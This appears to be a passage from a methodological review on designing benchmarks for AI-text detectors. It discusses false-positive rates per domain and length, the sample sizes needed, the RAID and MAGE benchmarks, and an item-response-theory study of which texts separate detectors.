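Human texts should date from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so that the label is certain, but the scoring model may have memorised some of them. For scientific abstracts, Dugan and colleagues instead used only papers from 2023 or later to rule out memorisation, at the risk that some authors had used a chatbot. Older texts seem the better choice for posts and news, because a researcher can leave out widely copied texts but cannot reliably find out later whether a person wrote a given post.

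An early date does not guarantee clean text. Ozaman checked a random sample of 52 human passages from the finished Kazakh benchmark and judged only 33 valid. Twelve were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation.

A benchmark should keep all texts by one author, and all AI versions of one source document, in the same split (training, calibration or test). Otherwise a trained detector can recognise the author or the subject instead of the signs of AI writing. Baidya and colleagues treated every answer as an independent text and describe no step to keep the two answers to a question together, so a detector may have been trained on the human answer to a question and tested on the AI answer. Ozaman grouped passages by topic and kept each group in one split. Passages in different splits could still come from the same newspaper, so the results apply to new topics but not necessarily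 to new sources.

### What to report for each cell

Five figures for every cell would show both how accurate a detector is and why it fails:

| Figure | What a poor value on posts would mean |
|---|---|
| AUROC | The detector ranks human and AI posts badly |
| TPR at 1% FPR | It misses AI posts when false alarms have to be rare |
| FPR at one threshold shared by all cells | A threshold set on mixed text doesn't suit posts |
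| FPR at the cell's own threshold | The calibration failed, perhaps because it used too few posts |
| 95% confidence interval for each of these | The cell has too few texts to support a conclusion |

The fourth row covers the length-specific thresholds of Janga and Zhan, extended to register.

A shared threshold can hide differences in false-positive rate between domains, as Dugan and colleagues' results for RADAR, a trained detector, show. Keeping the false-positive rate at 5% required a threshold of 0.022 on news, 0.695 on Reddit posts and 0.997 on movie reviews. A single threshold of 0.95 flagged only 1.23% of all human texts, but it flagged at least 5% of the human movie reviews, since 5% of them scored above 0.997.

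A pooled average can also rank detectors in the wrong order for posts. This table uses invented figures to show the share of AI texts each detector catches at a 1% false-positive rate in a benchmark with 900 AI articles and 100 AI posts.

| Detector (invented) | Articles | Posts | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| B | 85% | 50% | 81.5% |

Detector A has the higher pooled score because nine-tenths of the texts are articles, but detector B catches two and a half times as many posts. Someone choosing a detector for posts by the pooled score alone would wrongly pick A.

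### How many human texts each cell needs

A low false-positive rate takes many human texts to measure. If the true rate is $p$ and the texts are independent, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus $d$ requires about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.005^2} \approx 1{,}521$$

Each cell in the six-cell design needs about 1,500 human texts to measure a 1% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point, so the whole design needs about 9,000. With 500 texts per cell, the margin is 0.9 points, almost as large as the rate itself. A margin of 0.1 points would take about 38,000 texts per cell. The design needs fewer AI texts, since about 700 per cell are enough to measure an 80% true-positive rate to within three points.

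The figure of 1,500 assumes a fixed threshold, but fitting the threshold to a sample of calibration texts adds error. With 1,500 texts for calibration and another 1,500 for testing, the combined margin of error is about 0.7 points. Ozaman's confidence intervals include the calibration error because they come from resampling both sets many times and refitting the threshold each time.

Several posts by one person also provide less information than the same number by different people. Suppose 100 people wrote 15 posts each, and a detector's errors on two posts by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The 1,500 posts then provide as much information as 1,500/(1 + 14 × 0.05), or about 880, independent posts. Researchers can account for this by resampling authors, with all their posts, instead of single posts when they compute the confidence interval.

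### RAID, MAGE and newer benchmarks

*MAGE* covers more AI models than RAID but controls for less. MIRAGE, introduced in *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), has the strictest limits on length. The table compares them with the HC3 and ELI5 benchmark.

| Benchmark | Length | AI models and prompts | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | Free, with model averages from 186 to 404 tokens (human 379) | 11 models and the same prompt templates throughout | No separate variation of length, thresholds set for 5% FPR |
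| *MAGE* | Not matched | 27 models, but only OpenAI's received all three kinds of prompt | No TPR at a low FPR |
| MIRAGE | 90 to 220 words | 17 models | No short posts |
| HC3 and ELI5 | Within 20% | One model per dataset | Domain changes along with the AI model |

RAID comes closest to controlling for how the AI text was generated, because it crosses domain with model and decoding setting, although the repetition penalty was available only for the open models. Each domain has between 1,143 and 1,981 human texts, and seven of the eight have more than 1,500. ZeroGPT could not reach a 5% false-positive rate in every domain, but the other 11 detectors all caught a larger share of AI text in news than on Reddit, by between 0.2 and 18 percentage points. Each domain had its own threshold, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap, but text length still could. RAID is also limited to AI models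 from 2023 or earlier.

*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* reports that MAGE's standard test set has 28,741 human texts, an average of about 2,900 per source. The harder test, in which both the domains and the AI model are absent from training, has only 762 human texts from four sources. With about 190 texts per source, a 1% false-positive rate is about two texts, too few to compare such rates between domains.

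An old benchmark can include new AI models without changing its structure. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) added Llama 4 Scout and GLM-5.2 to MAGE while keeping its ten domains and its splits. For the harder test, the researchers had GPT-5.6-sol write from the same human texts used for the original GPT-4 versions, so comparing the two models keeps the human texts and domains fixed. The same approach could be used to update RAID.

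### Which texts tell detectors apart

Balancing the number of texts in each group does not make the groups equally useful for comparing detectors. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, using a method from educational testing, with texts as the exam questions and detectors as the students. They ran 14 detectors on 32,000 texts, half of them written by humans before ChatGPT. The texts were arXiv abstracts, news, Reddit fiction and Yelp reviews, and the AI versions came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

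In the simplest version of the method, a text has a difficulty $\beta$ and a discrimination $\alpha$, a detector has an ability $\theta$, and the chance of a correct verdict is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta)}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, a detector whose ability is one unit above the text's difficulty is right 88% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below is right 12% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, they are right 55% and 45% of the time, so the text hardly distinguishes between them. Zhao and colleagues used a version of this model with five abilities per detector, because detectors rely on different signals.

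The ranking of detectors changed with the domain. A detector based on each word's rank among the scoring model's predictions came first on arXiv, with an AUROC of 0.876, and tenth on Yelp, with 0.511. The ranking also changed with the choice of measure. On news, a RoBERTa detector had the highest F1 score, 0.666, but its accuracy was 50.4% and its AUROC was 0.434. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a program that labels everything AI-generated has an F1 score of 0.667, so the RoBERTa detector was doing little more than that.

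Domain had a stronger association with the texts' difficulty and discrimination than length did. Wilks' lambda, where 1 means no association, was 0.89 for domain, 0.97 for length and 0.37 for the human or AI label. But no text was longer than 512 words, and the shortest group included everything up to 150 words. A 13-word post and a 100-word review were therefore in the same length group, so the study probably understates the effect of length on social media.

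Human and AI texts differed in discrimination, or how well they separate good detectors from poor ones, and the difference was largest for short texts. On one of the five dimensions, the divergence between human and AI texts was 7.9 for short texts, 6.4 for medium ones and 5.6 for texts over 250 words. This does not mean that short texts are easier to classify, but it could affect how a benchmark ranks detectors. A benchmark whose short texts are mostly human could rank them differently from one whose short texts are mostly AI-generated, even if both have equal numbers of human and AI texts overall.

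The finding needs caution because each detector used one threshold for the whole benchmark. If that threshold led detectors to label most short texts human, they would tend to be right about short human texts and wrong about short AI texts, and that alone would make the two groups look different. The divergence on the same dimension was also only 0.97 when all lengths were combined, far below the figure for any of the three length groups, so the dimensions may not correspond between the analyses.

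Zhao and colleagues also picked 2,088 representative texts that roughly preserved the detectors' accuracy ranking. This subset is useful for a quick comparison, but several detectors scored higher on it than on the full benchmark. It also has at most 337 human texts per domain, too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate.

### Are matched data unrealistic?

People on social media don't write to a matched length, and chatbots don't match the length of other posts unless a user asks them to. For this reason, Dugan and colleagues left length out of their prompts, to stay close to how people use the models. On this view, a benchmark that removes differences in length discards real evidence and measures accuracy on texts that don't occur in practice.

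The objection is right that a platform needs a random sample of its own posts before it deploys a detector. That sample gives the best estimate of how many people the detector will wrongly flag there. But neither the sample nor the audit of six genres can show why accuracy is low, whereas a controlled benchmark can show whether longer posts, a new threshold or new training data would help.

Results for separate cells can also give a rough forecast for a real platform. If a share $w_c$ of its human texts falls in cell $c$, then at a shared threshold

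$$\text{FPR}_{\text{platform}} = \sum_c w_c\,\text{FPR}_c$$

The same formula works for true-positive rates, with the shares of AI texts as weights. On a platform where 90% of the AI texts are posts and 10% are articles, the invented detector A would catch 27.5% of them and B would catch 53.5%. This forecast becomes less reliable the more the benchmark's posts differ from the platform's, so a test on real posts is still necessary.

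In natural samples, nobody knows for certain whether a person or an AI wrote a recent post. Posts from before ChatGPT solve this problem for measuring false positives, but there is no equally simple source of real AI posts with certain labels. If AI replies on a platform tend to be longer than human ones, a detector may reasonably use length as evidence. Its developer should separately report how much accuracy depends on length, though, because a spammer can easily ask a chatbot for shorter replies.
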